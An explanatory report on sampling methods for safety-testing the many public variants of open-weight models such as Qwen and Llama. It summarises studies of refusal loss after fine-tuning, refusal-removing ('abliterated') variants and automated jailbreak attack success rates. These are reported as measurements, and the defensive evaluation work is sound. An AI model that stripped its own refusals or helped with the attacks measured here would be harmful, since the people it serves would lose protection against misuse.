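# Evaluating a population of fine-tuned and derived AI models from a sample

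## What is a population of model variants, and why is it not all tested?

A population of model variants is all the AI models and agents that people have derived from one base model (a trained model on which others build) or from one family of closely related base models. The most popular family, Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has more than 150,000 public descendants. Researchers and companies examine a few of these closely and have to infer what the rest are like. Survey statisticians do the same with households and ecologists with species. Much of their method also works for models, though how well depends on what the tester wants to know.

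### How people make variants

A language model consists mainly of weights, often billions of numbers, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download and change them.

The most direct way to change a model is to fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on new data, such as medical questions with good answers. This can change all the weights, and it produces a complete new model as large as the original.

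An adapter achieves a similar result by leaving the base weights unchanged and training only a small set of added weights, which the user loads with the base model. The best-known method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin tables to a table of weights. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. At a typical setting (rank 16), the two thin tables hold 131,072 numbers in total, less than 1% as many. Adapters therefore take little compute to train and are quick to upload.

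A merge combines the weights of two or more models without any training. The simplest method is to average the corresponding weights, which generally works only if the models come from the same base. A quantization is a copy of a model with the weights rounded to lower precision. A model with 27 billion weights takes up about 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which is small enough for a good home computer. People who quantize a model usually hope to keep its behaviour the same, but rounding slightly changes nearly every weight, and only a test can show whether they succeeded.

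The last kind of variant is the agent configuration, which does not change the model's weights. An agent is a model that a program allows to act over many steps, for instance by browsing the web or running commands. A configuration is one combination of model, prompt, tools, memory, budget and other settings. Ten prompts, ten sets of tools and ten budgets give a thousand configurations of a single fine-tune, and no public register lists them.

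### The model tree

A model tree records which model came from which. The base model is at the root, its direct variants are one generation below, and their variants are below them. A merge has several parents, so a record that includes merges is strictly a network. On Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, uploaders can add a tag that names their model's parent and records whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantization or a merge.

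*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses these tags to trace the family trees of models on the site. The researchers collected metadata for all 1.86 million models public at the time and later fetched each model's card, the page where its developer describes its purpose and performance. One tree starts from Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and contains 147 models in five generations. The base model has eighteen children, of which five are fine-tunes and thirteen are quantizations. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, have children of their own.

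Most trees are broad and shallow. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tune across the whole site, but only 40,922 chains of two such links. Each fine-tune in that count has one parent, so roughly four in five sit directly under the root of their tree. A few lines of descent run to nearly 40 generations.

The record is incomplete because it contains only the parents that uploaders logged, so a fine-tune with no tag looks like a base model with no relatives. It also lists each size of a model as a separate base, so the versions of Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.8 billion weights are the roots of two different trees, although one company made both. "Qwen" therefore covers several trees, and a tester has to decide whether to study one or all of them.

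Documentation is even sparser. Only 67.04% of the models had a card, and half of the cards had fewer than about 240 words. Models inside a tree nearly always had a card, but a child's card was on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derivative models had cards with wording such as "automatically generated", so someone looking up what went into a particular variant will often find a template.

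### How many variants there are

Hugging Face's *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026*, published on 14 August, counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives on the site and 82,506 derivatives of Google's models. The report, as quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research, also gave the growth over the first seven months of the year as roughly 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day, a pace of about 66,000 to 77,000 a year. By the end of November the number of Qwen derivatives had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of the site's autumn report. In September about one in seven new repositories of all types, including data sets and apps, came from software that identified itself as an AI agent.

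Alibaba's own count is about twice as large, at more than 300,000 derivatives of over 460 open models, according to a company statement that Fortune (2026) reported in August.

Part of the gap probably comes from the definition of a derivative. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 models in the Qwen family on its site, but over 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag. Another part may come from which platforms were counted. Alibaba's download totals span several platforms, as eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* notes, whereas Hugging Face counts only downloads from its own site, not from others such as China's ModelScope. Alibaba may well have counted derivatives across several platforms too.

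Counts from different sources are also a poor guide to change over time. China Daily (2026) gave a figure of more than 180,000 Qwen derivatives in January, and Hugging Face counted 113,000 two months later, but this does not mean that the family shrank. A percentage such as "2% of Qwen variants have this fault" means little unless its author says which of these populations it refers to.

### Variants and uses

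All these counts give a model that nobody runs the same weight as one with a million users. Downloads give a rough idea of use, and they are extremely concentrated. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, obtained Hugging Face's download history from June 2020 to August 2025 and counted at most one download per user per day. Of 1.88 million models, 851,000 had at least 200 downloads, and these took 97.6% of the total. A mere 2,875 models, those that had been among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week, took 49.6%. (Hugging Face's spring report credits the same 49.6% to just 200 models, apparently through a misreading of this study.)

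Downloads are more concentrated in the summer figures. According to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news article from 华尔街见闻 on the summer report, 85.6% of the site's 2.96 million models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of models accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. Both analyses find that downloads are concentrated in a small share of models, but their counts conflict. The summer figures imply that only about 426,000 models had reached 200 downloads, half as many as Longpre and colleagues had found a year earlier. Lifetime totals cannot go down, so the analysts must have counted downloads by different rules.

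Downloads are also only a proxy for use. Longpre and colleagues describe how vLLM, a program for running models, automatically downloads OPT-125M, a small old model that hardly anyone uses, in its own software tests. Downloads can also understate use, since a company may download a model once and serve it to millions of customers.

A count of variants and a count of uses describe different populations. A fault in 5% of variants could reach almost every user or almost none, depending on how widely those variants are used. A developer who wants to know what fine-tuning tends to do to a base model should study variants, while a regulator concerned with harm to the public will usually care more about uses.

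### What it would cost to test everything

A full test is the complete evaluation of one variant, as opposed to a cheap screen. It has no standard price, so the estimates here start from one recent benchmark. DeepSWE is a set of software tasks that every model attempts inside the same agent program. The average task cost $3.99 with the open model GLM-5.3 and $13.41 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 凤凰网科技 reports. Suppose a full test consists of 500 such tasks, each run once. The table adds a much cheaper case for small models and short questions, at an assumed ten cents a task.

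| Cost per task | One full test | 1,000 variants | 100,000 variants | 151,448 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $50 | $50,000 | $5 million | $7.6 million |
| $3.99 | $1,995 | $2.0 million | $200 million | $302 million |
| $13.41 | $6,705 | $6.7 million | $671 million | $1.02 billion |

These sums cover only computing, not human judgement or the work of getting each variant to run, which can be considerable when the card is a template. If one person spent one working day on each variant's transcripts, 151,448 variants would take nearly 690 working years. Testing new Qwen derivatives alone, at $1,995 a test, would add between $359,000 and $419,000 a day.

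At $50 a variant, the bottom of the price range, a large company or a government could still afford to test everything on the public list. Cost therefore rules out thorough tests of every variant, but not shallow ones.

### The language of sampling

From here on, this report uses an invented example. A family has 100,000 variants, and a tester can afford 1,000 full tests, which cost about $2 million in total at the middle price in the table.

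The population is everything the tester wants to draw conclusions about, here the 100,000 variants. The sampling frame is the list the tester draws from, and it rarely matches the population. A list from Hugging Face, for example, lacks every variant that a company keeps on its own machines, so testing from it gives no direct evidence about those variants. Frames also serve different purposes. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) follows about 1,500 mainline open models, which suits a study of the leading releases but not a study of what hobbyists upload.

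In a random sample, chance decides which variants are included, and the tester knows the odds. In the simplest version, every variant on the list has the same inclusion probability, in this case 1,000 in 100,000, or 1%. The thousand most downloaded variants would not be a random sample, and neither would a thousand chosen because they ran without trouble. Such selections can be useful. Longpre and colleagues paid people to annotate their 2,875 top models by hand and learned a great deal about what users download, although they could not learn from this what the typical model on the site is like.

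Prevalence is the share of the population that has a given trait. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 sampled variants give working instructions for a crime when a user asks politely. The best estimate of the prevalence is then 5%, or 5,000 variants in the family. Another random sample of 1,000 would have given a slightly different estimate, and a confidence interval reflects this variation. Here the 95% interval runs from about 3.6% to 6.4%. The "95%" means that if many testers each drew their own random sample and calculated an interval in the same way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true prevalence. The interval accounts only for chance differences between samples, not for variants missing from the list or errors in the test.

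A simple random sample also gives every variant the same chance of being tested, however much it is used. If downloads in the invented family were as concentrated as on Hugging Face as a whole, 1,500 variants would receive 99.2% of them. A random sample of 1,000 variants would include about 15 of those 1,500, and the other 985 or so would be variants that almost nobody downloads.

### Four questions

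People who ask whether a family of models is safe may mean any of four questions, and an evaluation designed to answer one well can be useless for another.

1. What is the average? A tester might want to know what share of harmful requests the variants refuse, taken over the whole family. A random sample suits this question well, and the number of tests it needs depends mostly on how much the variants differ from one another.

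2. How common is a fault? This asks for a prevalence, and a random sample works here too as long as the fault is not very rare. The tester also has to choose between the share of variants with the fault and the share of uses it affects.

3. Does a rare dangerous variant exist? Suppose that ten of the 100,000 variants would help a user build a biological weapon. A random thousand would miss all ten about nine times out of ten. This question calls for a search, guided by whatever hints there are about where such variants might be. One find settles the matter, while a clean result leaves it open.

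4. What is this particular variant like? A hospital about to install one fine-tune has little use for the family average, which is at best a first guess. It can test that fine-tune itself, or it can rely on tests of close relatives, to the extent that related models really do behave alike.

The same 1,000 tests have to be used for both questions, and choosing variants to suit one makes the other harder to answer. Testing the most suspicious variants gives a better chance of finding one of the ten dangerous ones, but it gives up the prevalence estimate, because 200 faulty variants among those 1,000 suspects would not mean that 20% of the family is faulty. If the tester instead draws all 1,000 at random, the prevalence estimate will be good, but the sample will probably include none of the dangerous variants.

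## How much do variants of one base model differ?

Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals of harmful requests. Other researchers have since measured how large the effect is and how much it varies between variants. This variation determines how much evaluators can learn from a sample. Testing one variant would be enough if fine-tuning always changed safety scores by the same amount. But if some variants lose fifteen points on a safety test and others gain five, the average of a few tests depends heavily on which variants were tested.

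### An audit of public fine-tunes

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, audited fine-tunes that other people had published on Hugging Face and measured how much refusal behavior these models had lost. The paper is mainly about a patch for restoring lost refusals.

The researchers took four popular base models with 1 to 2 billion weights and collected 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters that uploaders had tagged as descendants, leaving out merges and quantizations. A keyword search for terms about training and safety cut these to 1,298. They then used a language model to check whether each model card stated the task, the training method, the data set and any safety measures. Only 65 cards covered all four. The researchers went through the best-documented cards themselves, chose a varied set and finally kept two families, one based on Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and one on Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B.

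Of the 14 models in the resulting study set, three are official releases and 11 are other people's fine-tunes. Those 11 are only 0.6% of the 1,815 derivatives collected for the two families. Developers who document their work well may be more careful than most, but the researchers also deliberately included models whose makers had removed refusals or trained on harmful data, which tends to widen the spread. They warn that the set is not a random sample and that its averages do not estimate a rate for the whole site.

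Each model answered questions from 15 public benchmarks. The scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The safety score is the share of harmful requests that failed to get a harmful answer, averaged over five benchmarks. The cyber score does the same for help with computer attacks. A third score falls when a model refuses harmless requests that merely look suspicious. The table gives the change in points from the official instruction-trained model of the same family. (Instruction training is the stage that teaches a model to follow requests and to refuse harmful ones.)

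| Model | Purpose | Safety | Cyber | Accepting harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama group** | | | | |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Model before instruction training | −17.5 | −34.5 | +3.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Conversation, trained on content-safety data | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Calling software functions | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 |
| code-instruct | Programming | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 |
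| CyberXP_Agent | Assessing cyber threats | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 |
| Abliterated | Removing refusals | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 |
| APIGen-FC | Calling software functions | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Following instructions | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 |
| **Qwen group** | | | | |
| Sushi-Coder | Programming | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 |
| hh_harmful | Trained on harmful data | −2.7 | +2.9 | −18.6 |
| DynaGuard | Checking text against rules | +0.5 | −4.3 | −23.0 |
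| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Calling software functions | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 |

The eight Llama models lost 4.9 points of safety on average, but this mean depends heavily on one model, Llama-3.2-1B, which has the largest loss. It is the base model before instruction training, so it is the reference model's parent rather than its descendant. Without it, the mean safety loss is 3.1 points, and the mean loss on cyber falls from 4.8 points to 0.6.

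Even the mean loss of 3.1 points is very uncertain. The seven remaining safety results have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the mean) of 6.1 points, so the standard error is 2.3 points (6.1 divided by the square root of seven). With only seven results, the 95% interval extends 2.45 standard errors to each side of the mean. If the seven were a random sample, which they are not, the interval would run from a gain of 2.5 points to a loss of 8.7.

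Two of the seven, Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct, probably do not descend from the instruction-trained model either. Han and Takahashi measured how far each model's weights in one middle layer are from those of the reference. These two are 18.3% away, as is Llama-3.2-1B, while the other five are 0.9% to 3.8% away. The makers of the two most likely started from Llama-3.2-1B, in which case the models had no instruction-trained refusals to lose. The other five lost 0.9 points on average. An audit that compares a variant with the wrong parent can mistake a difference in ancestry for damage from fine-tuning.

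A model's stated purpose did not reliably predict its score. The maker of Aegis-SFT-DPO used a content-safety data set and the maker of Abliterated set out to remove refusals, yet Aegis-SFT-DPO's score fell far more. This may be partly because every model in the audit received the same standing instruction to refuse unsafe requests. The scores were measured under that instruction, so users may see different behavior without it.

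The four Qwen models gained 0.7 points of safety on average, but individual changes ranged from −13.5 to +18.5, so four models are far too few to estimate the mean of a larger population reliably. The models changed much more consistently on harmless requests, with all four refusing more of them, by 9 to 30 points. The model with the largest safety gain also had the largest rise in refusals of harmless requests. That rise may account for some of the gain, because a model that refuses more requests of every kind will look safer on a test of harmful ones.

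Results were equally mixed in two smaller groups of larger models. Safety scores rose by an average of 1.4 points across four variants of Llama-3.1-8B and fell by an average of 2.3 points across four variants of Qwen3.5-27B.

### Three sources of spread

Scores can differ between variants for three reasons:

1. Real differences. The makers used different data, methods or base models, and the variants behave differently as a result.
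2. Chance in training. A training program shuffles the data and picks some starting values at random, using a number called a seed. The same recipe with another seed gives a slightly different model. (Chance also affects the training of the base model, but all its variants share that one outcome.)
3. Error of measurement. A model may answer the same question differently on another try, the questions may be unrepresentative, or the judge that labels the answers may be wrong.

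If the effects of recipe, seed and measurement are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up. Suppose recipes contribute a standard deviation of 5 points, seeds 3 and measurement 2. The total variance is then 25 + 9 + 4 = 38, so the observed standard deviation is 6.2 points, about the same as for the seven Llama variants. Many other combinations would give the same total, and the audit cannot distinguish between them because it includes only one model from each recipe.

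Differences caused by the random seed used in training count as real in an estimate of the average over published variants, because users run the model that one particular seed produced. But an evaluator who wants to attribute a loss of safety to a data set, or predict a variant's behaviour from its recipe, has to separate the effect of the recipe from that of the seed. Measurement error is a problem in every case.

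### Differences between recipes

Researchers who train the variants themselves know every recipe and can change one part at a time. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) trained 264 variants of four base models with 7 to 8 billion weights on harmless conversations. They compared four training methods that need little compute: LoRA and IA³, which add a small set of weights, and prompt-tuning and P-tuning, which learn strings of numbers that go in front of the user's text. They dropped 10 variants that failed to run properly and 19 that had become very poor at conversation, leaving 235.

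Safety fell by an average of 2.6 points out of 100, which was not distinguishable from zero. The spread depended strongly on the base model and the fine-tuning method. The standard deviation was 14.8 points for variants of Mistral but 5.8 for variants of Qwen, and 10.9 for P-tuning but 3.1 for IA³. Mistral was also the least safe model to begin with, at 55 points against 84 to 94 for the others, and its developer describes no safety training.

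The average gives the four methods roughly equal weight, but people use some far more than others. Taraghi and colleagues also collected the settings of 49,982 public adapters, of which 48,007 used LoRA and only 448 used P-tuning, the method with the worst losses. In their experiments, LoRA tended to leave safety unchanged or improve it slightly. The average over real adapters of these base models would therefore probably be better than −2.6.

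The fine-tuning task matters too. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (June 2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues trained four base models on five harmless data sets with four LoRA settings each. They asked the resulting models 1,840 unsafe questions and used another model, Llama Guard 3, to classify the responses as safe or unsafe. The table shows the percentage of responses flagged as unsafe for the four data sets with checkable answers, in each case for the version that performed best at its task.

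| Base model | Before | School maths | Science reasoning | Multiple choice | True or false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

The figures of 48.7% and 35.8% come largely from mistakes by the judge, which the part on measurement below explains. Elsewhere in the table, even the direction of the effect depends on the base model. The smallest Llama model became less safe on every task, while Qwen3-4B, which started with by far the most unsafe answers, became safer on three of the four.

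Harmfulness also depends on when training stops. It generally rose during the first two passes through the data and then fell. By the fifth pass, both models with 8 billion weights were about as safe as at the start. The version from the last pass usually did best on the task, so a developer would most likely publish that one. A study that stops after one pass may therefore overstate the harmfulness of published variants.

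Harmful training data has a much larger effect than any of these choices. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on six data sets and attacked the resulting models with three programs that search for prompts to break a model's refusals. The attacks succeeded 18.8% of the time on the original model. The rate was 20.0% to 21.7% after training on general instructions, engineering, law or cybersecurity, but 42.5% and 61.7% after training on two collections of harmful answers. Scores for general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so a capability test would not have revealed the increased vulnerability.

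The study is much less informative about the four harmless data sets. The success rates for single attacks are all multiples of 1.25%, which suggests that each rate is based on 80 prompts. If so, the largest rise among these data sets, five percentage points, amounts to four prompts. Pandey and colleagues also measured the length, vocabulary, sentiment and toxicity of the data to find out which features make a model vulnerable. But they had only six data sets, two of them openly harmful, so many features that set those two apart would correlate with vulnerability, whether or not they cause it.

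In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues tested more directly whether training content has to be new to a model to make it less safe. They had a Llama model answer all the questions in two general data sets, then trained it on its own answers. It ended up far less harmful than when trained on the original answers to the same questions. Fine-tuning itself therefore did little damage in this case, and most of the damage came from what the original answers contained or how they were written. Format may have contributed, since He and colleagues (2024), as cited by Fraser and colleagues, found that harmless examples with lists, bullet points or mathematics did the most harm.

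When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the same data through OpenAI's service, it became less harmful than the original model. They suspect that OpenAI adds safety measures during or after training. Results from open models may therefore not apply to variants made through a company's service.

### Chance in training

Fraser and colleagues tested how much the random seed matters by training each combination of base model and data set five times, changing only the seed. They saved a copy after each of five passes through the data, for a total of 150 models, including those trained on the self-answered data. They gave each model 440 harmful requests and used the share it fulfilled as its harmfulness score. Fine-tuning on the original answers raised the score in every case, so the direction of the effect did not depend on the seed.

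The share of requests a model fulfilled varied with the seed. After four training passes, a Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Some of this gap comes from randomness in the answers. With 440 requests, that randomness alone would separate the highest and lowest of five scores by no more than about five points on average, so part of the nine-point gap probably comes from training. This was the widest gap, however, and most were smaller.

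The seed had a smaller effect in a multilingual experiment. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a model with 3.35 billion weights, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. An automatic judge, Qwen3Guard, flagged 5.2% of the original model's Korean answers to harmful requests. For the models fine-tuned with three different seeds, it flagged 19.2%, 15.5% and 18.9%. These rates differ from each other by at most 3.7 percentage points, while their average is 12.7 points above the original model's rate.

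They detected no change in English, so a test in English alone would have missed the problem. The Korean rate rose by about as much when they left Korean out of the training data, so a developer cannot limit safety tests to the languages used in training.

These experiments also show that a single training run provides little evidence about small effects. Changing the seed alone can produce a rise of two or three points, like those that Pandey and colleagues found after one run on harmless data.

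### Errors of measurement

The simplest source of error is variation between repeated runs of the same test. Fraser and colleagues tested some models five times at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how random a model's answers are, and at zero the model always picks the most likely next word. Scores varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals. One fine-tuned model scolded the user for a racist request on one try and fulfilled it on another. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average harmfulness of the Llama variants, but the ranges for different seeds overlapped so much that a researcher who tested only one model could have concluded the opposite. The higher temperature made no clear difference for Mistral.

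More tries reduce this kind of error, but they do not help if the judge is wrong. Han and Takahashi used three language models as judges and took the majority verdict. On 275,966 answers from models with their patch, all three agreed only 22.4% of the time. Nearly all the questions to the judges had two possible answers, so three judges answering at random would have agreed about 25% of the time. Agreement was higher on multiple-choice knowledge questions than on open-ended safety questions. The choice of judge could also reverse a result. For the variants of Llama-3.1-8B, the patch improved safety by 1.3 points under the majority verdict, but one judge alone found a loss of 3.8 points and another a gain of 2.5. Because the judges were this inconsistent, differences of a few points in the audit are weak evidence that the variants really differ.

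Fine-tuning can also produce answers that a judge cannot assess reliably. In experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, Qwen models trained on multiple-choice questions answered safety questions with single letters. Llama Guard flagged many of these answers as unsafe, although a single letter doesn't help someone who asks for a weapon. This explains most of the 48.7% in the table above. The researchers recommend measuring the coherence of answers as well as their safety, so that testers can recognise a broken model.

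Whether fine-tuning appears to have made a model safer can depend on the benchmark and the judge. After training on school maths, Llama-3.1-8B gave fewer harmful answers than the original on one set of safety questions and more on another. When Llama-3.2-1B was trained on general instruction data, Llama Guard's ratings showed harmfulness falling between the first and fifth passes through the data, while ratings from a second judge, which checks only whether the model complied, showed an overall rise. The difference between judges may explain an apparent conflict between the studies, since Fraser and colleagues used the second judge and saw no late recovery in safety.

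A model's compliance with a request doesn't show how harmful its response is. In the study by Fraser and colleagues, the judge counted both a bland remark about the economy and a list of obscenities as fulfilling requests for insults.

Only Nikkumbh and colleagues compared the judge's ratings of a change with those of human readers who did not know which model had written each answer. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team read answers from the original model and one fine-tuned copy. Their ratings showed rises in unsafe answers of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, compared with 14.1 in the judge's ratings, so the problem was real but the judge overstated it. One author detected no rise in separate readings of 94 and 145 prompts. On a second base model, IBM's Granite 4.1, the judge's ratings showed a rise of 21.1 points, but only two of four readers detected one.

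The judge also flagged the fine-tuned model's Korean answers to harmless questions 5.5 percentage points more often than the base model's. If that increase is entirely a reaction to the new style of answering, the true rise on harmful requests is closer to 7 points than 13. The judge's errors changed along with the model, so they don't cancel out in a before-and-after comparison, though many researchers assume they do. Statisticians can correct for a judge's errors if people re-read some of the answers, but a correction worked out on the base model would not be valid for its fine-tunes.

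### Which studies can separate the sources

| Study | What differed | Repeated training | Repeated tests of one model | Check on the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Takahashi | Public fine-tunes of many kinds | No | No | Three judges |
| Taraghi and colleagues | Base model, method, settings | Three runs, averaged | No | Second judge for some answers |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Base model, data, settings | No | No | Two judges, four benchmarks |
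| Pandey and colleagues | Data | No | No | No |
| Fraser and colleagues | Base model, data | Five seeds | Five tests for some models | Toxicity scores for hate speech |
| Nikkumbh and colleagues | Data, language, base model | Three seeds | No, answers were not random | Human readers |

Fraser and colleagues can separate random variation in training from randomness in the answers, but not from a consistent bias in their judge. Nikkumbh and colleagues can estimate that bias, but only for one language and one seed. Vishnubhotla and colleagues report the spread between training settings, which may include some random variation in training that they cannot isolate.

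None of these six studies drew public fine-tunes at random. The experimenters chose their recipes, and the auditors chose models by documentation and variety. The results are therefore only rough guides to the spread in a real family: about 6 points among seven Llama variants, and 3 to 15 points in Taraghi and colleagues' experiments, depending on the base model and the method. Testers could plan better from a small random pilot sample of the family itself, with some models tested twice.

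## How many variants must be tested to estimate an average?

The number of variants to test depends on how much the variants differ and how precise the estimate must be, and hardly at all on how many variants exist. If the tester asks each variant many questions, the choice of questions can affect the estimate more than the number of variants tested.

### The error of a simple random sample

Suppose the tester in the running example tests 1,000 of the 100,000 variants, chosen at random, and finds 106 unsafe. The estimated share of unsafe variants is then 10.6%.

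To find the likely error, give each unsafe variant a score of 1 and each safe one a score of 0. If a share p of the family is unsafe, the score of a randomly drawn variant has a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n, because high and low draws partly offset each other. The standard error is the square root of the result:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.106 and n = 1,000, the standard error is 0.0097, or 0.97 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the estimate is 10.6% plus or minus 1.9 percentage points.

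The margin shrinks in proportion to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many tests. A margin of 1 point would take about 3,640 tests, while 100 tests would give a margin of 6 points.

The same reasoning works for an average score, with the standard deviation of the scores in place of √(p(1 − p)). The seven Llama variants in Han and Takahashi's audit had a standard deviation of 6.1 points. In a family with that spread, estimating the average safety score to within 1 point would take about 143 randomly chosen variants. It would take about 840 with the standard deviation of 14.8 points that Taraghi and colleagues found among their Mistral variants. Both sample sizes are only guesses for planning.

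### Why the size of the family hardly matters

The formula doesn't include the size of the family because it treats every draw as independent. If no variant is drawn twice, the standard error is slightly smaller. The finite-population correction multiplies the standard error by √((N − n) / (N − 1)), where N is the number of variants in the family. The table shows the margin for 1,000 tests and a share of 10.6%.

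| Variants in the family | Margin (points) |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.35 |
| 10,000 | 1.81 |
| 100,000 | 1.90 |
| 10,000,000 | 1.91 |

The finite population correction depends on how much of the family remains untested. A thousand tests leave 99% of a family of 100,000 untested and 99.99% of a family of ten million, so the correction is nearly the same for both. Statisticians usually ignore it when the sample is less than 5% of the population.

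The sample therefore doesn't have to keep growing for a family that gains 200 variants a day, but it has to be redrawn from time to time to include newly uploaded variants.

### Many variants, few prompts

So far each variant has been judged only safe or unsafe. Testers often want a finer measure, such as the share of harmful requests that the average variant fulfils. This calls for two-stage sampling, in which the tester draws variants and then prompts for each one. Household surveys also sample in two stages. *Distribution and predictors associated with the use of breast cancer screening services* describes how the Demographic and Health Surveys draw small areas from a census and then households within each area.

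With n variants and m prompts for each, the variance of the estimated average is

(between-variant variance) / n + (within-variant variance) / (nm)

The between-variant variance measures how much the variants' true rates differ, and the within-variant variance measures how much a variant's individual answers vary around its own rate. For example, a family might fulfil 10% of harmful requests on average, with a between-variant variance of 0.0225 (a standard deviation of 15 percentage points) and a within-variant variance of 0.0675.

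More prompts reduce only the second term, while more variants reduce both. But every new variant has a fixed cost, since someone has to download it, start it and get its prompt format right. If loading a variant costs as much as 200 prompts, n variants cost n × (200 + m). Multiplying this cost by the variance and finding the m that makes the product smallest gives

best m = √((cost of loading a variant / cost of a prompt) × (within-variant variance / between-variant variance))

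Here that is √(200 × 3), or about 25 prompts per variant. The table compares several ways to divide a budget equivalent to 225,000 prompts, with a new random sample of prompts for each variant.

| Prompts per variant | Variants tested | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,119 | 1.76 |
| 5 | 1,097 | 1.12 |
| 25 | 1,000 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 750 | 1.09 |
| 500 | 321 | 1.65 |
| 2,000 | 102 | 2.91 |

Anything from 5 to 100 prompts does nearly as well as 25, so the tester needs only a rough idea of the variances. Medical researchers find the same when they decide how many measurements to take from each patient. In an example from *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency*, the formula gives 3.74 measurements per patient, and a trial with three, four or five costs almost the same.

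The best number of tasks per variant is smaller when each task costs more. At ten cents a prompt, loading a variant costs $20. If the tasks cost $3.99 each, as in the middle row of the earlier price table, and the variances stay the same, the best number is about four, so running a full test of 500 tasks on each variant is a wasteful way to estimate an average.

Testing many variants briefly is better than testing a few at length only when the aim is to estimate an average. Twenty-five prompts give only a rough estimate for any one variant, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points if its true rate is 10%. Short tests are also poorly suited to counting how many variants exceed a limit. Suppose the tester calls a variant unsafe when it fulfils more than 10% of harmful requests. A variant with a true rate of 5% will fulfil three or more of 25 requests about one time in eight, and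 the tester will wrongly count it as unsafe. Short tests also tend to miss faults that only a few prompts trigger.

### The same prompts for every variant

Most testers give every variant the same list of prompts, so if the list happens to be unusually provocative, all the scores rise together.

To include this effect, split the within-variant variance in two. Say that 0.03 of the 0.0675 comes from differences between prompts that affect all variants alike. The other 0.0375 comes from particular variants reacting to particular prompts and from randomness in the answers. With a shared list, the variance of the average is

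(between-variant variance) / n + (prompt variance) / m + (remaining variance) / (nm)

The middle term doesn't shrink as the tester adds variants, even if they test all 100,000. With 25 shared prompts it is 0.03/25, or 0.0012, which alone gives a margin of 6.8 points.

The remedy is to draw a separate set of 25 prompts for each variant from a large pool. With a pool of 1,840 questions, the size that Vishnubhotla and colleagues used, the margin for 1,000 variants would be about 1.3 points. The remaining prompt error matters only if the pool is meant to represent a wider range of questions. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on all questions of that type). A tester who cares only about the 1,840 questions can leave out the remaining prompt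 error and report a margin of about 1 point.

A shared list of prompts is better for comparing variants with each other or with their base model, because a prompt that raises every score equally does not affect the differences between scores.

The same arithmetic applies to anything all the tests share, including the judge. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three AI judges rate 141 answers to questions from a safety benchmark. Differences between judges made up 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and the effect of instruction wording on their ratings made up another 12.4%. Adding questions shrinks neither part. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

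Agent tests have a similar limit. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studied nine benchmarks in which models had run inside only two or three agent programs. Even unlimited extra tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, by at most about 0.10.

### What five official models can tell

The prompt term can be large in practice. In *Unpredictable Safety*, Bugaud (2026) gave five open-weight models 140 scenarios, 20 in each of seven subject domains, and asked for help with the harm three times per scenario. An AI judge scored the answers. The domain explained 36% of the variance in scores, the scenario within the domain 26%, and the identity of the model 15%. The remaining 24% came from differences in how individual models responded to particular scenarios.

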